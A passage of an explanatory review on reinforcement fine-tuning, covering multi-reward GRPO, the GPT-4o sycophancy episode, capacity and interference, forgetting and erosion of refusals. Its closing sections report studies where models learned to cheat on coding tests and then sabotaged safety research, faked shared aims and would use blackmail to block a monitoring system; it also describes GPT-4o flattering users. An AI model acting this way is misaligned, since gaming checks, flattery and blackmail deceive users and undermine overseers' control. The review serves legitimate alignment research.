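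Keeping the best of N responses involves only selection, so we can learn little from that result about the complications of real training. Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement fine-tuning than before, but they did not report that comparison separately for prompts where agreement scored higher. The evidence that agreement and reward are correlated is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much of the change from training is due to that correlation.

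### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies the probability of a rare output by the same factor as that of a common one with the same score. In practice, though, the algorithm can reward only outputs that the model produces. If a model finds a high-scoring trick once in a million attempts, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 outputs will include it. Turner similarly objects that theorems guaranteeing convergence to the highest reward assume far more exploration than a real system could survive. A careless shortcut may therefore stay undiscovered for a long time, then become common quickly once the model finds it.

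The formula also treats each request separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all requests, so training on one changes the answers to others, including some that never appeared in training. The 50 percent limit on care for one request therefore does not guarantee anything about a different one.

The limit also depends on the reference model staying fixed. If developers adopt the trained model as the new reference and train again, the multipliers compound. A second round with the same multiplier brings passing to 96 percent and care to 51 percent. If developers remove the penalty, nothing pulls the mix of careful and careless passing programs back to where it started, and chance differences in the outputs the model samples can move that mix either way.

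Finally, common algorithms do not aim at exactly this optimum. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO, which divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, in effect maximizes a rescaled version of the probability of a correct answer. This version rises whenever the probability does, so with a single right-or-wrong score, GRPO still aims to make correct answers more likely. With several scores, the spread of each one affects what the model learns.

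### Several rewards added together

A developer who sees outputs becoming less careful can score carefulness and add that score to the reward. Developers who use GRPO with several rewards usually add them up and normalize only the total. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that this discards information about trade-offs. Two outputs with the same weighted total receive the same value, even if one is correct but careless and the other is careful but wrong.

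*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when rewards are uncorrelated, the one that varies most has the most influence on that value. Each reward's correlation with the value is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. The second reward almost entirely determines which outputs become more probable, even if the developer considers the two equally important.

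Ichihara and colleagues found this problem when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more. A version of Llama trained with ordinary GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. It answered one request with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, its average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and an AI judge preferred its translations to the original model's in 35.6 percent of comparisons. When Ichihara and colleagues divided each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, the judge preferred the trained model's translations in 68.8 percent. The damage depended on the model, since the judge preferred the English-to-Japanese translations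 of the other two models after training with ordinary GRPO.

The standard deviation of a score that is either 0 or 1 depends on how often outputs succeed. It is 0.5 if half succeed and about 0.1 if one in a hundred does. A difficult goal may therefore have only a fifth of the influence of an easier one with the same weight.

This helps explain an experiment in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. A small DeepSeek model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. After training with GRPO, a larger DeepSeek model exceeded the limit in 2.1 percent of its responses on AIME, a competition-level test, down from 85.6 percent, and its accuracy fell from 55.4 to 50.2 percent. Reducing the weight on the length reward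 from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit.

Liu and colleagues first normalized each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues had done. This gave 53.1 percent accuracy on AIME, better than with GRPO but still below the starting point. Separate normalization cannot help when a group contains no correct answer, and if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, about 85 percent of groups of 16 contain none. Their second remedy gave the length reward only to correct answers. Combined with separate normalization, this raised accuracy to 57.7 percent, with 12.3 percent of responses over the length limit. In the economic model's terms, the rule makes the two tasks complements, because a short response receives the length reward only if its answer is correct.

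Separate normalization gives every reward a similar influence, which may not be what the developer wants. It can also magnify noise: *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by a small standard deviation makes updates noisier. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports better and more varied outputs without this division when scores came from a reward model. A reward that varies little between outputs may be important but rarely earned, or it may be mostly noise, and the developer cannot tell which from its standard deviation.

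Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change only the number by which GRPO divides. In their example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up 91 percent of the variance of the total, so that reward largely determines how strongly the whole group changes the model. They replace the variances and covariances in the divisor with correlations, which don't depend on scale. A coding model with 7 billion parameters, trained this way on seven rewards, solved 24.1 percent of held-out programming problems, compared with 15.8 percent for GRPO and 16.2 percent for Liu and colleagues' method. But its programs ran without errors only 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 85.5 percent for the GRPO model. The method doesn't change the sum of the rewards, so a reward with a large spread still has the most influence on which outputs training favors.

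### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a problem with combined rewards in ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the models' behavior. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It adds that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. In a comment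 reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, former OpenAI employee Ryan Lowe called using thumbs-up data risky.

OpenAI's explanation fits both mechanisms, because agreement can be correlated with approval and a new reward can reduce the influence of an older one. But OpenAI called it an early assessment and published neither the weights nor an experiment that removed the new signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the explanation cannot establish how much of the sycophancy came from user ratings.

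Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The company judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please raters would tend to do well. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the model because users had responded well. It has since said that it will add such a check and will block a release over concerns about behavior even when the user trials look good.

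## Does limited model capacity act like a worker's limited attention?

A language model's parameters could play the same role as the contractor's hours. Their number is fixed and every task uses them, so an adjustment that improves a model's mathematics can make its French worse. Researchers call this *interference*. One possible cause is a lack of *capacity*, or room to represent different skills. If that is the cause, larger models should show less interference.

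### The arithmetic of one training step

Training measures a model's error on a task with a number called the *loss*, and it adjusts the parameters to make this number smaller. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for two tasks and η is the step size, a step on task 1 changes the loss on task 2 by approximately

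−η × (g₁ · g₂)

The inner product g₁ · g₂ is the sum of the two gradients' parameter-by-parameter products. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines two gradients as conflicting when this inner product is negative, because a gradient step on one task then raises the other task's loss.

For example, take a model with two parameters, a step size of 0.1 and g₁ = (2, 1). The step lowers task 1's own loss by about 0.5. Its effect on task 2 depends on g₂:

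| g₂ | Inner product | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | −3 | Rises by 0.3 |
| (1, −2) | 0 | Does not change |
| (1, 1) | 3 | Falls by 0.3 |

The three rows correspond to a positive, a zero and a negative cross-effect C₁₂ in the economic model. The rule is an approximation for small steps, but it can work well. *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.84 between predicted and actual changes in a model that both interprets and generates images.

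Unlike C₁₂, the inner product can change sign from one training step to the next as the parameters move. A model that has lost a skill through interference may also need more training to recover it, whereas a contractor who stops giving advice still knows how and can start again once the bonus for punctuality ends.

### Scarcity and conflict

A model can lose a skill because it lacks the capacity for it (scarcity) or because training followed a poor optimization path (conflict). Two small examples show the difference.

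Suppose a model has one parameter, x. Task 1 has a loss of ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, and task 2 has a loss of ½x², which is lowest at x = 0. No value of x minimizes both. Training on both equally leads to x = ½, where each loss is ⅛. This scarcity resembles the contractor's shortage of hours.

Now add a second parameter, y, and change task 2's loss to ½(x + y)². The model has enough capacity for both tasks, because both losses are zero at x = 1 and y = −1. But suppose x and y start at zero, where task 2's loss is already zero, and training uses only task 1. Training raises x to 1 and leaves y unchanged, because task 1's loss doesn't depend on y. Task 2's loss rises to ½. This is conflict, and training on both tasks together would fix it, bringing both losses to zero without a larger model.

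Researchers can tell the two apart by training networks on the same tasks separately, all at once and one after another. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) did this with a set of game-like tasks called DMLab. A network that learned all the tasks at once did about as well as separate networks, so it had enough capacity for all of them. When the tasks were learned in sequence, performance on each one began to fall as soon as training moved to the next. Replaying stored experience from earlier tasks almost eliminated this decline.

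### How a model stores more features than it has dimensions

A neural network's capacity is less rigidly limited than a worker's hours. At each layer, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers, and many researchers think of a feature, such as being written in French, as a direction in the space of possible lists. A space with 1,000 dimensions has only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it has many more if the directions may overlap slightly. By using overlapping directions, a model can store more features than it has dimensions, which is called *superposition*.

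*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, a network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighboring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with a strength of 1 also registers as 0.31 on each neighbor.

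These errors do the most harm when several features occur together. If each feature is present 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, then a feature that is present appears alone 66 percent of the time. If each is present half the time, it appears alone 6 percent of the time. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that frequent or important features therefore tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while packing rare features together does little harm. A contractor can't use an hour spent on punctuality for anything else, but a model can store one more rare feature by accepting slightly larger errors in others.

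A wider model, with more dimensions, should make smaller errors. If the directions are evenly spread, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1 divided by the width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) argues that the part of the loss due to these errors should shrink at the same rate. According to a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the loss of publicly available language models falls as 1 divided by the width to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. The review cautions that the supporting measurements concern the models' output layer and don't establish why loss falls in the network as a whole.

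### Gradient surgery

If conflict is the problem, a developer could try to remove it from the gradients. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a way to do this. When two gradients conflict, their method replaces g₁ with

g₁ − [(g₁ · g₂) / |g₂|²] g₂

and changes g₂ in the same way before adding the two. Here |g₂|² is the inner product of g₂ with itself. In the first row of the table above, (2, 1) becomes (0.8, 1.6) and (−2, 1) becomes (−0.8, 1.6). Each altered gradient has an inner product of zero with the other task's original gradient.

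Yu and colleagues expected conflicting gradients to cause trouble when one is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then improves the dominant task less, and worsens the other more, than the first-order rule predicts. Conflict alone is not harmful in their view, because a step along the average gradient still reduces the total loss. On simulated robot-arm tasks, a network trained with gradient surgery learned all the tasks in a set of ten and about 70 percent of those in a set of fifty. A single network with ordinary training learned fewer than half of the tasks in either set.

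Later comparisons were much less favorable. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the tasks' losses and used standard techniques to stabilize training and prevent overfitting. No specialized method consistently beat this approach, even on the robot tasks. On a set of 40 face-labeling tasks, gradient surgery was also about 35 times slower. Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not test.

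They also prove that gradient surgery is equivalent to changing the weights on the tasks. In the example, the altered gradients add up to (0, 3.2) and the original ones to (0, 2). Both sums point in the same direction, so surgery has only made the step 60 percent longer. If one gradient had been larger, surgery would have given more weight to the smaller one.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10 to 90 percent. A larger share improved the French translations but worsened the Chinese ones, so the results formed a curve of trade-offs. Gradient surgery and other specialized methods for multi-task training only reached points on that curve. Making the model deeper, which raised its size from 120 million to 187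 million parameters, shifted the whole curve so that both translations could improve at once.

The share of each language in the data works rather like a bonus rate, because it selects one of the available compromises. A larger model allows better compromises, as a longer working day would for the contractor. When capacity is scarce, though, the developer may not be able to select every compromise by adjusting the task weights. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that in linear models with too few parameters, some of the best compromises, especially balanced ones, may be unattainable with any choice of weights.

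### Do the trade-offs shrink as models grow?

Limited capacity acts mostly like limited attention when models learn many tasks together from the start. The most detailed evidence comes from *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), which begins with a simple network that can keep only a fixed number of features. The best such network keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is how often a task occurs multiplied by how much the feature matters to that task.

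Suppose task A makes up 95 percent of the data and task B 5 percent, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The first four features of task A have utilities of about 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, while the first feature of task B has a utility of 0.05. A network with room for four features uses all four for task A, even though the fourth adds little. With room for five, it also keeps the first feature of task B.

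This resembles how the contractor divides his hours, since a fixed total goes wherever the return is highest. It also suggests a limit to what larger models can solve. A feature that matters only for an unrewarded quality has zero utility however wide the network is, so adding capacity does not create any reward for learning it.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text and inserted examples of two artificial tasks at controlled frequencies. Larger models learned much rarer tasks than smaller ones did. Models also learned less from 100 examples given together every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same. In small models, updates from ordinary text largely undid what the model had learned before the next examples arrived.

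The gradients fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between the gradient from ordinary text and the gradient from one of the inserted tasks, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a model with 20 million parameters, the overlap was 0.10 ± 0.09 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with one billion parameters, it was about zero, ± 0.02. Scarcity and conflict are therefore linked, because limited capacity makes one task's updates more likely to disturb another task. Huang and colleagues measured gradients for only one inserted task and a chosen set of neurons, and they did not test the largest language models.

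Languages offer a test on natural data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They modeled the loss on each language as

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, D the amount of data in that language, and L∞ the loss that would remain however large N and D became. They estimated φ at 0.11, so quadrupling the number of languages makes the term for limited model size about 16 percent larger. A developer who wanted to quadruple the number of languages without making any of them worse would need about 1.4 times as many parameters. Languages do compete for capacity, then, but only mildly, and the penalty is smaller in larger models.

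Fine-tuning, by contrast, can lower a model's scores even when it has enough capacity. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate good answers in mathematics, science, logic and programming. When they mixed the four subjects, the model improved at all of them, and its score on logic puzzles rose from 31 to 34 percent. When they trained it on one subject after another, that score fell to 9 percent. The mixed training shows that the model had room for all four subjects, so conflict between them caused the collapse. In another experiment, staged training lowered the average score by 8.3 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 11.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter one, about a fifth of the starting score in each case.

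Other studies of size and fine-tuning disagree with one another:

- **Less forgetting in larger models:** in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model forgot substantially less than a model from the same family with half a billion.
- **More forgetting in larger models:** *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports this across a wide range of sizes.
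- **No clear effect of size:** in *RL's Razor* (2025), larger models gave up old skills for a new one on the same terms as smaller models. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship for most capabilities.

Some of the disagreement may come from training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found severe forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model, but suitable settings gave similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), mixing in some of the original pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting. Neither remedy adds parameters, so limited capacity cannot explain most of the forgetting they prevent. Capacity may still play some part, since the same paper found that larger models trained on less text were easier to fine-tune.

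### When training on one task helps another

Tasks can also be complements. In Longpre and colleagues' formula, ψ is −0.04, which means that a model needs slightly less data in each language when it learns more languages. The developer who quadruples the number of languages needs 32 percent less data per language.

Longpre and colleagues estimated the effect of one language on another for 38 languages. Two languages that shared a model usually interfered with each other, though less if they used the same script. Some languages, such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, did help one another. But help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, the benefit of language A to language B had almost no correlation with the benefit of B to A (−0.11). The inner product of two gradients is the same in both directions, as is C₁₂, so neither reliably predicts what happens over a whole training run.

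Larger models seem better able to benefit from multitask training. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) found that a model with 176 million parameters already had much less interference than smaller ones, and that in still larger models the language pairs began to help one another. The amount of data matters too. Xin and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with French and Romanian, for which they had only about 600,000 examples. The two languages still competed on the training data, but on new sentences a single mixture of roughly 30 to 70 percent was best for both.

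Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement fine-tuning on one subject usually improved scores on others. Training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5 percent. Across the twelve pairings of a training subject with a different test subject, ten scores rose, one did not change, and one fell by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. Imitation training on one subject lowered scores on the others by an average of 5.1 points.

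Their explanation is that reinforcement fine-tuning changes the parameters in nearly unrelated directions for different subjects. The overlap between those changes was about 0.00001, no more than expected for two random directions in a space with a billion dimensions. That could explain why training on one subject did little harm to the others, but not why it helped them. The changes from imitation were also more than 200 times larger, so size may account for part of the difference between the two methods. All four subjects have answers that are right or wrong, so the gains may not extend to qualities such as courtesy or readability.

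Mixing tasks during reinforcement fine-tuning can also unintentionally favor some of them. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks produce much larger gradients than others and so dominate the updates, although the model doesn't necessarily improve more on those tasks. This is like accidentally paying a worker a higher bonus for one task.

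### Adapters and separate models

A developer can reduce interference by giving tasks different parameters. One common method is to train an *adapter*, a small set of additional parameters, while leaving the original model unchanged. If each task has its own adapter and the developer loads it only for that task, training on one task cannot affect another.

An adapter shared by all tasks gives no such protection. Zhu and colleagues were training their model with an adapter when its score on logic puzzles fell from 31 to 9 percent. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), neither an adapter nor a model size of 8 billion parameters kept the gradients for differently worded prompts from conflicting.

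Interference can also return when a developer combines parameters that were trained separately. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate copy of their model on each subject and added all the changes to the original. The combined model kept about 95 percent of the separate copies' performance when they were trained with reinforcement fine-tuning, compared with about 66 percent when they were trained by imitation. *CAMFT* (2026) reports that such conflicts are concentrated in a few pairs of tasks and shrink when the developer decides before training which parameters each task may change.

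Separate models avoid interference between tasks but can't share what they learn. When Yu and colleagues divided an image-recognition problem into 20 tasks, separate networks averaged 67.7 percent accuracy, while one shared network with gradient surgery reached 71 percent. On their set of robot tasks, separate networks eventually learned all ten but needed about two million more training samples.

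Assigning tasks to separate models is also much harder when the principal wants several qualities in the same piece of work. A developer can use one model for French and another for mathematics, but the same program has to pass its tests and be easy to read. A second model could rewrite the first one's code to make it clearer, but it would also have to keep the program working.

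## What happens to unrewarded behaviour during reinforcement fine-tuning?

Reinforcement fine-tuning can erode a model's other abilities, though usually less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. In some experiments, models that learned to cheat on programming tests also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to programming.

Behavior outside the rewarded task could change because the new task takes over capacity that the old behavior needs, because nothing in training keeps the old behavior from drifting, or because the model generalizes from whatever earned the reward. If capacity is scarce, protecting the old behavior should make the new task harder to learn. If the old behavior merely drifts, protecting it should have little effect on learning the new task, and the direction of the change should have little to do with what the reward encouraged.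 If the model generalizes, the direction should depend on what the reward encouraged and on how the model interpreted it.

### Reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning compared

*RL's Razor* compares supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on three separate tasks: mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Reinforcement fine-tuning used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Six general benchmarks then measured how much ability the model had lost in areas such as common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. As accuracy on the new task rose, GRPO left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

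The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, measured on the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96 percent in a small image classifier that took less compute to study. The size of the change in the classifier's parameters accounted for 34 to 58 percent, depending on how size was measured.

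GRPO moves a model less because it trains only on outputs that the model already produces. *RL's Razor* proves that, under idealized conditions and with a reward of 0 or 1, this training ends at the always-successful model closest to the starting point. If the model can represent any mix of outputs, that closest model is the reference model with its failures removed. In the earlier programming example, 60 percent of the reference model's programs passed, half of them careful and half careless. Removing the failures gives a KL divergence of log(1/0.6), or about 0.51. Supervised fine-tuning on only the careless passing programs would also produce a model that always passes, but with a divergence of log(1/0.3), or about 1.20.

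The image classifier forgot even less with supervised fine-tuning than with reinforcement when its labels were chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible. Every version of the classifier had the same number of parameters and learned the same task, so a shortage of capacity alone can't explain why some forgot more than others. *RL's Razor* leaves open why a large shift on the new task damages old skills.

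Later work mostly supports the finding that reinforcement fine-tuning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that training on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), supervised fine-tuning substantially lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on two sets of arithmetic word problems, while GRPO largely preserved them. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept more of its internal circuits under reinforcement but learned the new task more slowly.

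The evidence for KL divergence as a predictor is less consistent. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found no association between divergence and old-task accuracy under GRPO, but a clear one under a different training method. GRPO kept old-task accuracy stable in that experiment, so there was little decline to predict.

### Forgetting over a sequence of tasks

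*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests understated forgetting. Some used benchmarks much older than the model, which may have seen them in pretraining, and others used only a narrow range of tasks. Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads both images and text, on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The model earned reward for correct answers and lost some for answers under 20 words. The table gives its average accuracy on the five tasks, measured right after training on each task and again at the end of the sequence, and its average score on outside benchmarks.

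| Training method | Just after each task (%) | At the end (%) | Outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement again did less damage than supervised fine-tuning, but the damage was still considerable. Results for GRPO also varied widely around the average. On RealWorldQA, which asks about photographs of everyday scenes, the score fell from 68.2 to 47.6, while on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, it rose from 56.9 to 65.1. The model had just trained on mathematics, so generalization is a natural explanation for that gain.

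The results for CPO help show whether accuracy was lost to scarce capacity or to drift. After each task, CPO marks the parameters that moved most during training and penalizes further movement in them during later tasks. If the five tasks had been competing for scarce capacity, this protection should have made the later ones harder to learn. But accuracy just after training was almost the same as with GSPO, and far more of it survived to the end. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters brought almost no benefit. The model therefore had room for all five tasks, and most of the accuracy loss under GSPO was avoidable. Even with CPO, however, the score on RealWorldQA fell to 49.4.

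The KL penalty does not reliably prevent such losses. Luo and colleagues explain that developers compute it on prompts from the current task, so it does not directly restrain changes in the model's responses to other prompts. A penalty computed on mathematics answers, for example, does not measure changes in how the model answers questions in French. In their tests, adding the penalty to GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy on the five tasks from 48.5 to 52.2 percent, but brought no consistent gain across the three model sizes. It also made new tasks harder to learn. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise reports that removing the penalty made little difference.

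A penalty on old prompts would give a guarantee, though a loose one. Luo and colleagues prove that if scores run from 0 to 1 and responses have at most H tokens, the average score on an old task can change by no more than

√(H × D / 2)

where D is the average KL divergence per token on that task's prompts. With responses of up to 1,000 tokens and a D of only 0.0001, the score could still change by as much as 22 percentage points.

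### Refusal of harmful requests

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement fine-tuning that rewarded only correct mathematics answers or working code. The models answered 1,418 prompts from five test sets covering hate speech, physical danger and other harmful subjects, and a separate model judged whether each response was harmful. The share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points across six models trained with reinforcement fine-tuning, and rose by 24.8 points in two models trained with supervised fine-tuning.

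The average decrease in harmful responses comes entirely from two models that started as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that already gave harmful responses to most of the prompts. Weighted by number of prompts, Cho and colleagues' published results show a fall of about 15 points in those two models and an average rise of about 2 points in the other four. The fairest comparison is between models that started as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Reinforcement raised their share of harmful responses by about 4 points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by about 25. Reinforcement still did much better, but "maintains safety" slightly overstates this result. The supervised models came from other projects and trained on different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

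Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation that is essentially the covariance rule Shapira and colleagues use for sycophancy. If safety and success are statistically independent among the reference model's responses to a prompt, rewarding success does not change the share of safe responses. But this result, like the covariance rule, applies to one prompt at a time, so it does not show that training on mathematics and programming leaves responses to harmful requests unchanged.

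The KL penalty is also unlikely to explain the result. In the models that Cho and colleagues trained themselves, β was 0.0001 or 0.001. Even at 0.001, the optimum would multiply the weight of a correct answer by e^1000, so the penalty would barely restrain the model. Cho and colleagues also stopped training early, which probably limited how far the models moved from their starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives evidence that this distance matters. Models that had learned safe behavior through GRPO became less safe and less helpful as fine-tuning on school mathematics moved them further from where they started, although larger models lost less.

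### When general abilities survive

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *VERIF* that two models showed little or no decline in general abilities after being trained to follow detailed instructions. Half of the reward came from automatic checks on length, format and keywords, and half from a language model that judged requirements such as style and content. TULU 3 SFT improved from 68.4 to 84.5 percent on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Its score rose from 78.8 to 83.4 on school mathematics and barely changed on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, going from 36.4 to 36.0. The other model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, lost 1.4 points on competition mathematics but gained 3 on school mathematics.

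The training data may explain much of the contrast with Luo and colleagues' results. Peng and colleagues used about 22,000 instructions built from four general collections, so training kept exercising a wide range of abilities. Luo and colleagues trained on five specialized tasks in sequence, with no further practice on earlier ones. The rewards also differed, since skill at following instructions helps in almost any test, while skill at reading financial charts is less widely useful. Neither paper varied the data, the reward and the length of training separately, so it is unclear how much each one matters.

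There is much less evidence on honesty and tone. *RL's Razor* included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, but its main comparison averages that score with those from the other benchmarks. Luo and colleagues included POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that are not in an image. The score fell from 87.2 to 83.7 after GRPO, though this may reflect poorer vision rather than less honesty. Peng and colleagues used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges whole responses, so tone may affect the score. TULU 3 SFT's score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, while the DeepSeek model's fell from 16.6 to 15.5. None of these benchmarks separately measures qualities such as courtesy, which the contractor in the economic model neglects.

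### When cheating spreads

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks taken from the company's real training program. The models earned the reward without solving the problems, and they also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. When the researchers told the models during training that this kind of cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but their other misconduct became much less common. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that this other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent.

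Training a model on a narrow task can lead to broad misconduct, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Describing cheating as acceptable in the training instructions can reduce this effect, and is called *inoculation prompting*. Jose and Stastny reproduced both effects in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO for only 24 steps on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could earn the reward by exploiting weaknesses in how the tests ran. They then combined ten measures of misconduct into one score, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or falsely accuse a colleague to gain influence. The score rose as the model learned to cheat. With inoculation prompting it stayed much lower, close to that of models that never learned to cheat.

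Scarce capacity cannot explain this pattern, because cheating on a test does not use up capacity a model needs to refrain from blackmail, and changing the instructions does not add any. The economic model does not account for the effect either. Its contractor responds to the size of a bonus and the cost of his effort, so describing the same bonus differently would not change how he divides his hours.

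Drift is harder to rule out. Models trained on a version of the problems without the weaknesses did not become more misaligned, but a model that seldom earns a reward also changes little under GRPO. Inoculation prompting, which instructs a model to show an unwanted trait during training, may itself reduce how much training has to change the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Inoculation Prompting*, and add that the model may learn to show the trait only when instructed to. Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) sketch a mathematical version of the idea in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*.

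Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model cheats on 10 percent of tasks, training raises this to 90 percent, and half of the increase carries over to situations with different instructions. Cheating in those situations rises by 40 percentage points. If an instruction that permits cheating already raises the rate to 80 percent before training, then training to 90 percent adds only 10 points, of which 5 carry over.

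Another experiment by Jose and Stastny better separates drift from generalization. They first trained Llama on about 19,000 artificial documents describing AI systems that cheat on rewards as *consequentialist*, meaning that they judge actions by their results. After the model then learned to cheat on the same programming problems, it gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents alone nor the cheating alone had this effect. Random drift would not have followed the content of the documents, so the model must have generalized from cheating to a trait it had learned to associate with cheating.

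Jose and Stastny also tried to prevent misconduct from spreading by giving the model about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. The model then expressed approval of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were higher than those of models not given the documents (0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36). A developer relying on the model's stated opinions would have expected the opposite. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing association between cheating and misconduct, but they tested only one model and one set of problems.

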